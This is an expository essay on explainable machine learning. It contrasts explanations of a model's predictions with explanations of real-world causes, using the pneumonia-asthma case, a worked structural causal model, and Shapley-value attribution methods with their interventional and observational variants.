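# Why predictive models rarely reveal true causes, and what evaluating their attributes can show

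## Two things an explanation of a prediction can be about

A predictive model is a rule for estimating something unknown about a case from what is already known. A hospital's model might take a patient's age, temperature and medical history and return the probability that the patient will die. A computer usually fits the rule to records of past cases. The model's inputs are its attributes (also called features, predictors or covariates), and the quantity it estimates is the outcome. Many accurate models, including neural networks, combine their attributes in ways nobody can follow by reading the fitted rule. The field of explainable or interpretable machine learning develops methods for explaining their predictions. An explanation of a prediction can be about why the model gave that output or about what causes the outcome in the world.

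In a pneumonia study from the mid-1990s, the two kinds of answer were opposite. The study aimed to predict which patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the rest as outpatients. One method it tested produced readable if-then rules, one of which gave patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of dying than other pneumonia patients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that this pattern was present in the records. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The lecture slides *Transparent ML* (Caruana, 2017) add that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner.

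The model gave such a patient a low risk because the file recorded asthma, and the rule lowers the estimate for asthma. That explains the prediction completely and correctly, but it doesn't explain why such patients survived. They survived largely because doctors treated them early and aggressively. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher than average, so a hospital that treated the model's rule as a medical fact would have sent home some of the people it most needed to admit.

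The neural networks were the most accurate models in the study. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86 (the probability that a model ranks a random patient who died as higher-risk than a random survivor), compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes. The researchers still judged the neural networks too risky to use on patients. Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but the researchers could see the weight it gave asthma and change it. They could not tell what other similar patterns a neural network might have learned.

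Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 attributes. They used a model whose prediction is a sum of terms, each of which a doctor can inspect as a graph. The asthma pattern reappeared. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, and they suspected these patterns had the same origin. The model was also the most accurate of the five they compared on these data, but they warn against reading it causally. The graphs accurately show how the model makes its predictions, but those predictions rest on correlation, and refitting the model after adding or dropping an attribute would change the graphs of the other attributes.

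The asthma rule was correct under the hospitals' existing practice, where asthmatics did die less often, and an estimate of their risk should reflect that. Caruana (2022), in later slides, calls the unrepaired model good for health insurers but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to forecast deaths given the care patients now receive, while a doctor deciding whom to admit is about to change that care and needs to know what effect the change would have.

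### The domain level and the model level

Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko named the two kinds of explanation in their 2008 paper *Explaining Classifications for Individual Instances*, which also proposed a method for explaining single predictions. Domain-level explanations are meant to find the true causal relationship between the attributes and the outcome, while model-level explanations are meant to show how a particular model makes its predictions. They consider the domain level usually unreachable except in artificial domains, where the researcher knows all the relations and probability distributions in advance.

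The generator (many authors write "data-generating process") is the process that produces the data, including its causal relations and probabilities. Someone who writes a program to produce data specifies those causal relations and can check an explanation against them. Nobody has such a program for the hospital records. *Prediction can be safely used as a proxy for explanation* (2022), a paper on Bayesian regression models, describes the same limit in statistical terms. Researchers can check directly whether a model recovers the true parameters of a process, such as the real effect size of a treatment, only in artificial settings where they have the true process. They must then hope that their real data resemble those settings well enough.

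A randomised trial can establish that a drug lowers mortality even when most of the biology is unknown, so calling true causes "unreachable" is too strong for science in general. The claim is much easier to defend if it is about what someone can learn from a fitted model and its training data alone.

Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko call the accuracy of a prediction and the correctness of its explanation "orthogonal", meaning that either can be good while the other is bad. If a model estimated a patient's chance of dying from the first letter of the surname, its predictions would be worthless, but "because the surname begins with K" would be a correct explanation of one of them. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko also expect more accurate models to allow better explanations at the domain level, bringing the two levels closer together. The two claims are compatible because the first is about explanations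 of the model and the second is about explanations of the world. But in 2008 they wrote only that "we may assume" the second claim, and the pneumonia study is a difficult case for it. The asthma pattern in that study helped to predict deaths, so making a model more accurate did not require removing the pattern.

In a glossary in *Explaining Predictive Model Decisions*, Robnik-Šikonja and Štrumbelj (2014) keep both levels, but they present the claim that better models enable better explanation at the domain level as something "empirical observations show" rather than as an assumption. In *Explanation of Prediction Models with ExplainPrediction*, an article about a software package, Robnik-Šikonja (2018) no longer names the levels. He writes that true causal relationships are "typically hidden" outside artificial domains, and concludes that only explanations of a particular model's prediction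 process are of practical importance. He keeps the orthogonality and the claim that better models enable better explanations, but drops the words "at the domain level".

Without those words, it is hard to say what "better" means. If an explanation's correctness does not depend on whether the prediction is correct, a more accurate model should not produce more correct explanations of itself. Robnik-Šikonja suggests an answer elsewhere in the article, noting that trained models are rarely perfect and that the error in their probabilities carries over into the explanations. That amounts to comparing an explanation with the one a perfect predictor would have given, which makes sense of the claim and of the tests on artificial data behind it. But this comparison does not lead to causes, since a perfect predictor of deaths in those hospitals would still have given asthmatics a lower risk.

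The 2018 article's terms are also easy to confuse with those from 2008. It uses "instance explanation" for an explanation of one case and "model explanation" for what is usually a summary of many cases, but both are model-level explanations in the 2008 sense.

### Neighbouring distinctions

Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, describes nature as a black box that takes in input variables and produces responses. He says people analyse data either to predict future responses or to extract information about how nature associates responses with inputs, and he divides these people into two cultures. The data modelling culture, to which he assigns 98% of statisticians, assumes a particular form for the inside of the box, such as a linear regression, and estimates its parameters. The algorithmic modelling culture treats the inside as complex and unknown, looks for any function that predicts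 the responses well, and judges it by its predictive accuracy.

Breiman complains that the majority's conclusions are "about the model's mechanism, and not about nature's mechanism", and may be wrong if the model imitates nature badly. His example is a study that regressed salaries at a university on gender and 25 measures of academic performance. The coefficient for gender was statistically significant, and people accepted this as strong evidence of discrimination. Breiman objects that nobody had first asked whether the data could answer the question.

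That is close to the warning Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko give, but the two cultures are ways of building models, while the two levels are things an explanation can be about. Readers can confuse the levels with models from either culture. Bonvini, Mishler and Kennedy (2021) point out in *Comment on "Statistical Modeling"* that a reader can mistake the importance scores of an opaque algorithm for causal effects just as easily as the coefficients of a regression. In *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling"*, Judea Pearl (2020) recalls that on first reading he thought Breiman was separating models that describe data from causal models of the process behind them, although the word "cause" did not appear. Shmueli's *To Explain or to Predict?* (2011) draws a related distinction based on the purpose of modelling. Explanatory modelling uses data to estimate a function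 and so test causal hypotheses, whereas predictive modelling uses the function to generate good predictions of new values.

*What Does Explainable AI Explain?*, a doctoral thesis (Freiesleben, 2023), divides explanations more finely, by whether they are about the model or the phenomenon and whether they concern association (which values go together) or causation. In its running example, a model that predicts strokes, each of the four combinations matters to a different person.

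| | Association | Causation |
|---|---|---|
| The model | How do predictions vary with an attribute? A physician asks when she disagrees with a prediction. | How does the prediction change if someone alters an input? An insurer asks, to see whether customers could game the model. |
| The phenomenon | How does an attribute vary with stroke itself? A scientist asks, looking for new predictors. | How does the risk of stroke change if someone alters the attribute? A patient asks, hoping to lower it. |

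Many explanation methods produce statements such as "If this patient's body-mass index had been 27 instead of 33, the model would have predicted no stroke." This answers the insurer's question. The statement is causal, since changing the input changes the output, but the input is a number fed to a computer. It does not establish whether losing weight would protect the patient, which is the question in the bottom right-hand cell. Robnik-Šikonja writes that perturbation methods, which alter inputs and observe the output, try to capture the causal relationship between the inputs and outputs of a given model. That description also belongs in the top row.

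The domain level of 2008 matches the bottom right-hand cell, and the model level covers the top row. The older scheme has no name for the bottom left cell, which is a gap. One example that belongs there is that asthmatics in those hospitals died less often of pneumonia. This is a fact about patients and would be true even if nobody had ever fitted a model, but it is not a fact about what asthma does to the lungs. The "better explanations" of more accurate models seem to belong in this cell too. In *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, König and colleagues (2022) show how to design methods that use a model to learn about the phenomenon itself, and they state that without additional assumptions such inferences reveal only associations.

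### Causal vocabulary and the tobacco example

The difference between an association and a cause is easier to examine in a system small enough to write out in full. The tobacco example below is invented and not based on medical data. It has five variables, each measured as a deviation from its average in arbitrary units.

| Variable | Stands for | How its value arises |
|---|---|---|
| X | smoking | X = noise |
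| F | stained fingers | F = X + noise |
| M | lung damage | M = X + noise |
| Y | disease, the outcome | Y = M + noise |
| S | cough | S = Y + noise |

Each equation has its own noise term, which stands for everything else that affects that variable. The five noise terms are independent of one another, and each has mean 0 and variance 1.

A set of equations like this, together with the probabilities of the noise, is a *structural causal model*. Each variable has one equation, in which the right-hand side produces the left. Rearranging the last line to put Y on the left would be valid algebra, but it would misdescribe the system, because the disease causes the cough. A *causal graph* shows only which variables directly cause which, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Here the arrows are X → F, X → M, M → Y and Y → S.

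A variable's role depends on its position in the graph. A *confounder* is a common cause of two other variables, and it makes them vary together even if neither affects the other. Smoking, for example, confounds stained fingers and disease. A *mediator* lies on the path from a cause to its effect, as lung damage does between smoking and disease. In the pneumonia records, intensive care was a mediator between asthma and survival.

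A *collider* is a common effect of two variables. Suppose doctors admit pneumonia patients to intensive care for either asthma or a severe infection, and that the two are unrelated among pneumonia patients overall. Admission is then a collider, and asthma and severe infection will be related among the patients in intensive care. A patient there without asthma must have a severe infection, while a patient with asthma may have a mild one. Holding a collider fixed creates an association between its causes, whereas holding a confounder fixed removes the association it was producing.

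Two further terms describe data without referring to causes. The *joint distribution* of a set of variables gives the probability of every combination of their values. An analyst could learn it by recording X, F, M, Y and S for an unlimited number of people without interfering with any of them. Two variables are *conditionally independent* given a third if, once the third is known, learning one of the two gives no further information about the other. Stained fingers and disease vary together across the whole population but not among people who smoke exactly the same amount, so F and Y are conditionally independent given X.

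An intervention needs its own notation because it differs from an observation. Writing do(F = 2) means that someone sets F to 2 from outside, for example by painting fingers. In the structural causal model, this replaces the equation for F with the constant 2 and leaves the other four equations unchanged. Observing F = 2 leaves all five equations unchanged and selects people whose fingers are already stained, who mostly smoke more than average and so have more disease. Bonvini and colleagues say that understanding the effect of one variable on another means predicting what happens when someone artificially manipulates the first.

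An intervention effect is the change in the average outcome for each unit by which someone raises a variable in this way. The equations of the tobacco example fix the effects on disease exactly:

- Smoking (X) has an effect of 1, all of it by way of lung damage.
- Lung damage (M) has an effect of 1.
- Stained fingers (F) have an effect of 0, since F appears in no other variable's equation.
- Cough (S) has an effect of 0. Disease produces the cough, and suppressing the cough leaves the disease as it was.

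## How a model's prediction is explained

The intervention effects in the tobacco example are facts about an invented world. A fitted model is a separate causal system, in which the inputs determine the output. Anyone who can run the model can change an input and record what happens to the prediction, as often as they like and without risk to a patient. These experiments can answer the model-level question once it is stated exactly.

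A single prediction is usually explained by attribution, which gives each attribute a score for its share of the output. Attribution methods estimate that share by hiding the attribute and measuring how the prediction changes. A model fitted to four attributes needs four values to run, so the methods hide an attribute by filling in other values for it and averaging the resulting predictions. They differ in how many attributes they hide at once and which values they fill in, and both choices change the scores.

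### Hiding one attribute at a time

EXPLAIN, the method Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko proposed in 2008, hides a single attribute of a case from a model that returns, for example, the probability that the case belongs to the class "will develop the disease". It puts each of the attribute's possible values into the case in turn, leaves the other attributes as they are, and runs the model each time. It then averages the predictions, weighting each one by how common the value is in the data. For a numerical attribute, Robnik-Šikonja explains, the method divides the range into intervals and uses the midpoint of each.

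The attribute's score is the original prediction minus this average. A positive score means that the attribute's actual value raised the probability of the class, and a score of zero means that hiding it made no difference. EXPLAIN can report the difference in probabilities directly or convert it into *weight of evidence*, which compares odds:

weight of evidence for Aᵢ = log₂ odds(class, all attributes known) − log₂ odds(class, Aᵢ hidden)

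The odds of a probability p are p / (1 − p). On this scale, a move from 0.98 to 0.99 counts about as much as a move from 0.50 to 0.67, because each roughly doubles the odds.

The 2008 paper includes an example small enough to work by hand, with four attributes, A1 to A4, that are each 0 or 1. The class C is 1 if A1 is 1 and A2 equals A3, and 0 otherwise. A4 is irrelevant. Assume that the model has learned this rule perfectly and that all sixteen combinations of values are equally common.

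The case (1, 0, 0, 1) belongs to class 1. Changing A1, A2 or A3 alone would move it to class 0, so hiding any one of them gives an average prediction of 0.5, which has odds of 1 and a logarithm of 0. The original prediction of 1 has infinite odds, so the calculation needs a small correction to keep the probability below 1. With that correction, A1, A2 and A3 each score 4.09. (This is the base-2 logarithm of 17, the odds after adding one imaginary case of each class to sixteen real cases of class 1.) A4 scores 0 because changing it does not change the class, and all four scores match the rule.

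The case (0, 0, 1, 0) belongs to class 0, but the method can't explain why the model put it there. If A1 changes to 1, A2 and A3 still differ. If A2 or A3 changes so that the two are equal, A1 is still 0. No single change alters the output, so all four attributes score 0, including the three that determine the class. Each score is correct only as a measure of the effect of changing one attribute alone.

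The cause is redundancy, because the case meets two conditions and either alone would have put it in class 0. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, reduce the problem to the expression "1 OR 1". Someone who knows logic can work out the result from either value alone, so hiding one value at a time would lead to the conclusion that neither matters.

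### Averaging over every subset

Štrumbelj and Kononenko's remedy, which Robnik-Šikonja calls IME, is to hide attributes in every possible combination. For each set S of known attributes, their method first averages the model's predictions over the hidden attributes, assuming that every combination of their values is equally likely. It then subtracts the average prediction with no attributes known to get the set's value, v(S).

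The prediction explained for (0, 0, 1, 0) is the probability of class 1. When no attribute values are known, the average prediction is 1/4, because four of the sixteen combinations belong to class 1. The table leaves out A4 because it never changes the prediction.

| Known attributes | Average prediction | v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/4 | 0 |
| A2 alone, or A3 alone | 1/4 | 0 |
| A2 and A3 | 0 | −1/4 |
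| A1, with or without the others | 0 | −1/4 |

We can reveal A1, A2 and A3 one at a time and assign each change in the average to the attribute just revealed. There are six possible orders. In four of them, A1 comes first or second, and revealing its value lowers the average from 1/4 to 0. In the order A2, A3, A1, the average falls to 0 when A3 is revealed, because we then know that A2 and A3 have different values, so the whole change is assigned to A3. In the order A3, A2, A1, it is assigned to A2. Averaged over the six orders, the scores are −1/6 for A1, −1/24 for A2 and −1/24 for A3. They add up to −1/4, which is the model's prediction of 0 minus the average of 1/4.

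These scores are Shapley values. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint enterprise among its members. The attributes take the place of the members and the change in the prediction takes the place of the proceeds. For n attributes, the score of attribute i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum covers every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of attributes in the set. The second bracket is the change that attribute i makes when it joins S. The first is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

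Shapley proved that only this formula satisfies four conditions. The scores must add up to the value of the full set. Two members who make the same difference to every set must receive the same score, and a member who makes no difference to any set must receive zero. If two games are added together, each member's score in the combined game must be the sum of its scores in the two games. The formula is therefore the only fair division in this sense once someone has chosen v, but Shapley's proof doesn't provide a way to calculate the value of a set of attributes.

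IME also differs from EXPLAIN where EXPLAIN seems to work. For (1, 0, 0, 1), EXPLAIN gives the three relevant attributes equal scores, while IME gives A1 a score of 1/3 and A2 and A3 scores of 5/24 each. A1 scores higher because learning its value alone raises the average prediction from 1/4 to 1/2, while learning A2 alone leaves it at 1/4. The IME scores sum to 3/4, the amount by which the prediction exceeds the average. EXPLAIN's differences in probability are 1/2 for each of the three attributes, or 3/2 in total, which is twice that amount. Both methods describe the same model correctly. EXPLAIN measures how much the prediction depends on one attribute when all the others are fixed, and IME divides the whole difference between the prediction and the average among the attributes.

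Each extra attribute doubles the number of subsets, so going through all of them soon becomes impossible. Štrumbelj and Kononenko estimate the scores by sampling instead. Each sample starts with a random order of the attributes and a random set of input values. The procedure makes two copies of those values. In both copies, it replaces the value of every attribute that comes before attribute i in the order with the value from the case being explained. In one copy, it also replaces the value of attribute i. The difference between the model's predictions for the two copies is one sample, and the average over many samples approaches the Shapley value. In the worst case, about 65,000 samples per attribute are needed to put 99% of the estimates within 0.01 of the true score, however many attributes there are. The total computing time still grows with the number of attributes. On a dataset with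 279 of them, explaining a single prediction of one model took more than an hour on an ordinary laptop of the time.

One of their tests used data in which every attribute was irrelevant to the class. They let a neural network overfit these data, so it learned accidental patterns and was right only half the time, no better than guessing. IME still explained what the network had learned. They note that such an explanation reveals little about the concepts behind the data but does show what the model learned from the data. The correctness of an explanation is thus independent of the model's accuracy, a property Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko had called orthogonality.

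### Which values to fill in

IME treats all combinations of hidden values as equally likely, which is harmless in an artificial domain where they are. In real data, attributes are correlated. Suppose a model uses both smoking and stained fingers, and someone wants to hide smoking for a person whose fingers are heavily stained. One option is to fill in the amounts that people with such fingers typically smoke. This is the *observational* approach, because it conditions on the attributes that remain known. The other option is to fill in amounts from the whole population, whatever the state of this person's fingers. This is the *interventional* approach, and it breaks the correlation between the known and the hidden attributes. In symbols, with f for the model and x_S for the known values:

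- Observational: v(S) is the average of f(X) among cases in which the attributes in S equal x_S.
- Interventional: v(S) is the average of f over the whole population after someone overwrites the attributes in S with x_S.

Both versions subtract the overall average prediction, so the value is zero when no attributes are known. They agree if the attributes are independent and generally disagree otherwise.

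Writers have not always distinguished the two. Robnik-Šikonja's 2018 article defines the prediction with hidden attributes by an observational formula, but its procedure for EXPLAIN is interventional, because it weights the filled-in values by their overall frequency, regardless of the other attributes. The same mismatch appears in SHAP, a widely used software package for Shapley-value attributions that Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017. They defined the value of a set observationally, found it hard to compute, and approximated it by assuming that the attributes were independent.

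Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the approximation is itself the right definition. They wrote partly to stop other researchers from trying to improve SHAP by estimating the observational version more accurately. Their main example has two attributes, each 0 or 1, that are always equal in the data and are 1 in half the cases. The model returns the first attribute and does not use the second. For the case (1, 1), the prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 1/2, which leaves a difference of 1/2 to divide between the two attributes.

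Under the observational definition, the first attribute can be inferred from the second, so knowing either one raises the average prediction to 1, and each scores 1/4. Under the interventional definition, overwriting the second attribute leaves the average at 1/2, so the second attribute scores 0 and the first scores the full 1/2. An observational score above zero therefore does not show that the model uses the attribute.

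This seems to violate Shapley's condition that a member who makes no difference receives nothing. Janzing and colleagues explain that the condition applies to v, not to the model. Conditioning on the second attribute changes the observational v, so the attribute makes a difference in that game even though the model, which the user wanted to know about, ignores it.

Their general argument uses the do() notation. They treat the model's inputs as causes of its output. Finding the effect of one input requires setting its value while the others vary as they normally do, because merely observing its value would mix in the influence of correlated inputs. The average output after setting the inputs in S to x_S is exactly the interventional average above. Setting these inputs cuts their link to the remaining inputs, whose correlations with each other are unchanged.

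The intervention here is on the inputs of a program. Janzing and colleagues distinguish the true attributes of an object from the numbers that someone enters into the algorithm, and they say that they are not discussing causal relations outside the computer. The argument therefore needs little causal knowledge, only that the inputs cause the output, which is true of any program. It would hold even if the thing being predicted were a cause of the attributes.

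In the tobacco example, people whose fingers are stained to degree F have an average disease level of F/2, so a model that receives only F should predict F/2. For a person with F = 2, the model predicts 1, while the population average is 0. Changing that input to 0 lowers the prediction by 1, so the interventional attribution for stained fingers is the full 1. This is correct as a causal effect of the input on the prediction. But cleaning the person's fingers would not change the disease, because the effect of F on Y is 0.

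Janzing and colleagues also offer numerical evidence, but it adds less than their argument does. They used linear models, in which the prediction is a weighted sum of the attributes, and took the correct attribution to be the attribute's weight multiplied by the distance of its value from the mean. In 1,000 runs with simulated data and 1,000 with smartphone motion data, the interventional scores came closer to this standard than the observational scores did. But the standard is the same as the interventional definition for a linear model, so the experiments measure how far the observational scores depart from the interventional ones. Anyone who doubted the interventional definition would also doubt the standard.

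The interventional approach also has a drawback. In the example with two identical attributes, it has to run the model on the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur. A model's predictions may be erratic on combinations absent from its training data, and those predictions then enter the average. A dishonest developer can also exploit this by building a model that discriminates on realistic inputs but not on the artificial ones that the explanation method generates.

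In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice between interventional and observational scores depends on the purpose. They fitted a linear model to health-survey data on 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement. The model did not receive body-mass index, so interventional scores gave it no credit. Observational scores gave it substantial credit because it is correlated with the attributes in the model. They say this can be useful when a lender has removed a sensitive attribute from a model, because observational scores can indicate that the model still depends on it indirectly.

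Two further experiments illustrate their case. In the first, they trained a model to predict loan defaults and ranked each applicant's attributes by one kind of score or the other. They then set up to ten attributes to their average values, in order of rank. The predicted odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking, as one would expect, because setting an attribute to its average is the change that the interventional score of a linear model measures. The test changed only the model's inputs. It shows how an applicant could get a better prediction, which is useful to someone who has been refused a loan, but a better prediction does not necessarily mean a lower chance of defaulting.

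The second experiment tested how well attributions identify the genes that determine an outcome. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response by summing the values of 40 randomly chosen genes and adding noise. They then fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to select one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by observational score recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional score, because observational scores spread credit across correlated genes. Interventional scores did better with a model that itself spreads weight across correlated genes than they had with the sparse model.

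Being "true to the data" in this sense is still not the same as finding causes. In the gene experiment, the outcome was a direct sum of some of the attributes and could not influence any of them. The tobacco data are not so simple. For a person with X = 2 and F = 2, a model that uses only smoking predicts 2, and observational scoring gives a quarter of the credit to stained fingers, although neither the model nor the disease depends on them. Observational scores reflect correlation regardless of causal direction, so they belong in the bottom left-hand cell of Freiesleben's table, with statements about how attributes vary with the outcome. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes another definition, which conditions by intervention and uses causal knowledge about the attributes.

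Researchers still disagree about how to connect a model to Shapley values. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls the question "a source of controversy", and a survey from the same summer starts from the lack of agreement. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every attribution method makes assumptions, and they ask researchers to report theirs along with the scores.

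Their simplest example is a model that multiplies two inputs, evaluated at (1, 1). Compared with (0, 0), the prediction rises from 0 to 1, and each input receives 1/2 of the credit because changing either one alone would leave the prediction at 0. Compared with (1, 0), the prediction also rises from 0 to 1, but the second input receives all the credit because only that input differs. Both answers are correct. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They point out that many such disagreements arise between methods that calculate different quantities, so matching results would be surprising.

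### Whether attributions reflect what a model has learned

Attribution scores can be computed once a definition is chosen, but they are useful only if they depend on what the model has learned. In a well-known demonstration from 2019, an attribution method highlighted a photographer's watermark, which was more common on one class of picture than the other, in pictures that a model had classified as horses. Many people took the result as proof that attributions can expose a model's reliance on an irrelevant clue. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested that inference by changing how useful the watermark was while keeping its appearance the same.

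They took 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the collection. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures, so it helped predict the animal. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it didn't help. The third had no watermarks. They trained convolutional neural networks, a standard type for images, on each version and tested every network on all three. The table gives the AUC.

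| Trained on | Tested: mostly on dogs | Tested: on half of each | Tested: no watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark mostly on dogs | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Watermark on half of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks in the first row performed much worse once the watermark stopped indicating dogs, which shows that they had learned to use it. The networks in the second row did not have this weakness. An attribution method that reveals what a network has learned should therefore give the watermark much more importance for the networks in the first row than for those in the second.

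Clark and colleagues applied five common methods, all of which work back from a network's output to the pixels. For each picture, they divided the average importance of the pixels in the watermark's area by the average over the whole picture. This ratio was about 1 for pictures without a watermark and, in all three groups of networks, about 2 for pictures with one. Whether the test picture contained a watermark accounted for 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method, while whether the watermark had been a clue or useless noise during training accounted for 2% to 3%. The effect of training was in the expected direction and statistically significant, but far too small to notice by looking at an image of the importance scores.

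The importance maps also looked much like the output of a simple edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the network at all. Clark and colleagues conclude that the methods respond mainly to salience, meaning how much a part of a picture stands out. To test this further, they reversed the colour encoding so that high numbers stood for dark pixels. The pictures contained the same information, and the retrained networks performed equally well. Yet two of the five methods now gave the watermarked area less importance when the watermark was present than when it was absent, and a third did so for two of the three groups of networks.

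A second study used 30,000 pictures of animals and vehicles and altered the brightness of the whole image. For networks that had learned to use brightness as a clue, the AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when brightness was no longer a useful clue. But four of the five methods gave brightness more importance in brighter pictures and less in darker ones, whether or not it had been useful in training.

One possible defence of the methods is that an attribute can influence a model without being informative about the outcome. A network trained with useless watermarks may have learned to subtract them from the picture, in which case its output does depend on those pixels. Networks trained without watermarks also did slightly worse when one appeared, so they were responding to it in some way. Clark and colleagues consider both possibilities, but neither explains why the scores differ so little between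 networks that used the watermark as a sign of a dog and those that did not, or why recoding the colours reverses the scores.

The choice of reference point may explain part of the reversal. Integrated Gradients, one of the five methods, multiplies each pixel's influence by its difference from the same pixel in a reference picture. If the reference is all zeros, a common default according to Sarpong and Commey, a pixel whose value is zero receives no credit, whatever the network does with it. These are the black pixels under the usual encoding and the white ones under the reversed encoding. On this reading, the method does measure something definite about the network, but few people looking at the resulting image would realise that it shows a comparison with a reference picture, such as an all-black one.

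Clark and colleagues acknowledge that their study has limits. They tested one kind of network and five methods with default settings, and they did not control how informative the animals and vehicles themselves were. They did not test EXPLAIN or IME, and images are harder than a table with a few columns. The results count against the assumption that any popular attribution method will reveal what a model relies on, but not against the claim that people can find this out. Clark and colleagues knew which networks relied on the watermark because they had changed the test pictures and measured the effect.

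### Reading attributions as causes

Even an attribution that describes the model correctly can lead people to claim more than it shows. Sarpong and Commey list three such claims that they say have appeared in published applied papers, although they cite no examples and give no count. They hold that standard attribution methods support none of the three without strong further assumptions about how the data arose. Some of the claims are more wrong than others.

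One interpretation is that an attribute caused the prediction. If "attribute" means the number entered into the model, this is close to what Janzing and colleagues defend, since inputs cause outputs. The interpretation is wrong if the reader takes "attribute" to mean the real-world thing the number represents. It also suggests a single cause, whereas a Shapley value is an average over many combinations of known and hidden attributes.

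An attribute's score compares its actual value with a reference, so even within the model it doesn't measure how much the prediction would change if the attribute rose by one unit. In the model that predicts disease from stained fingers, the person with F = 2 has a score of 1, but raising F to 3 would raise the prediction by only 0.5. In nonlinear models, the score may not even have the same sign as the effect of a further increase.

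The last claim is that one attribute matters more than another for the underlying phenomenon, which is a claim about the world rather than the model. Someone could fit one model to the tobacco data using only stained fingers and another using only smoking. An explanation would attribute the first model's predictions entirely to stained fingers and the second's entirely to smoking, although the disease has the same causes in both cases.

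## Why an accurate predictor need not rely on causes

Each of those two models used only one attribute. A modeller would normally include smoking, lung damage, stained fingers and cough together and fit the weights to the data. In the tobacco example, the most accurate model then relies on one cause and one symptom of the disease, rather than on causes alone.

Fitting a model to a numerical outcome usually means choosing the weights that minimize the average squared difference between prediction and outcome. That average depends only on the joint distribution of the attributes and the outcome. An attribute lowers it by carrying information about the outcome that the other attributes lack, and this information is equally useful whether the attribute causes the outcome, results from it, or does neither. If two causal structures are observationally equivalent, meaning they produce the same distribution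 of observed data, the same weights are best for both.

### The best predictor in the tobacco example

Let n_Y and n_S be the noise terms in the equations for disease and cough. Then Y = M + n_Y, and S = Y + n_S = M + n_Y + n_S. As an estimate of disease, lung damage is wrong by n_Y and cough is wrong by n_S. Both noise terms have variance 1 and they are independent, so an average of the two estimates should be better than either. Giving cough a weight of w and lung damage a weight of 1 − w leads to:

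prediction = (1 − w)M + wS = M + w(n_Y + n_S)

error = Y − prediction = (1 − w)n_Y − w·n_S

error variance = (1 − w)² + w²

The error variance is smallest, at 0.5, when w = 1/2, so the predictor is (M + S)/2 and its error is (n_Y − n_S)/2.

No other weighted sum of the four attributes does better, because this predictor's error is uncorrelated with all four. If the error were correlated with an attribute, changing that attribute's weight would reduce the error. Smoking, stained fingers and lung damage are unrelated to the noise terms n_Y and n_S, so they are uncorrelated with the error. Cough contains both noise terms in equal amounts, but their contributions to its correlation with the error cancel. If the noise is normally distributed, no nonlinear rule does better either.

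| Attribute | Weight in the best predictor | True effect on disease |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking (X) | 0 | 1 |
| Lung damage (M) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Stained fingers (F) | 0 | 0 |
| Cough (S) | 0.5 | 0 |

Only the weight for stained fingers matches the true effect. Smoking starts the process but gets no weight, because it affects the disease only through lung damage and adds no information once lung damage is known. Lung damage gets a weight equal to half its true effect, and cough gets the same weight despite having no effect on the disease. More data would not correct these weights, since an analyst with unlimited records would find the same ones.

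Disease has a variance of 3, one unit each from the noise in smoking, lung damage and disease itself. The predictor's R-squared, the share of that variance it accounts for, is 1 − 0.5/3 = 5/6. Without cough, the best predictor uses only lung damage (M), its error variance is 1, and R-squared falls to 2/3, so a modeller who wants accuracy will keep cough. Cough alone, with its best weight of 3/4, has an R-squared of 3/4, which makes it a better predictor of disease than smoking and lung damage together.

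A doctor can sensibly use the cough to judge how ill a patient is, but would be mistaken to read its weight of 0.5 as a reason to suppress it.

Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) give a similar example with simulated data in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*. They generated an outcome and five attributes from linear equations in which every direct effect was 1. Their fitted model had an R-squared of 0.943 and gave all five attributes weights of about a third in absolute value, although three of them did not cause the outcome. They add that even a model that relied only on direct causes would not be enough to guide action, because changing one attribute in the world may change others. In the tobacco example, the model that uses only lung damage gives it the correct weight of 1, but working out the effect of giving up smoking also requires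 knowing that smoking damages the lungs.

### Attributes that help without being informative

Cough is at least associated with the disease. An attribute can also earn a weight in the best predictor when it is completely independent of the outcome. Suppose there are two attributes:

x₁ = y + d

x₂ = d

Suppose x₁ = y + d and x₂ = d, where y is the outcome and d is a disturbance independent of it. The predictor x₁ − x₂ equals y exactly, so x₂ has a weight of −1 even though x₂ alone doesn't help predict y. If y and d have equal variance, x₁ alone has an R-squared of 1/2, x₂ alone has 0, and the two together have 1.

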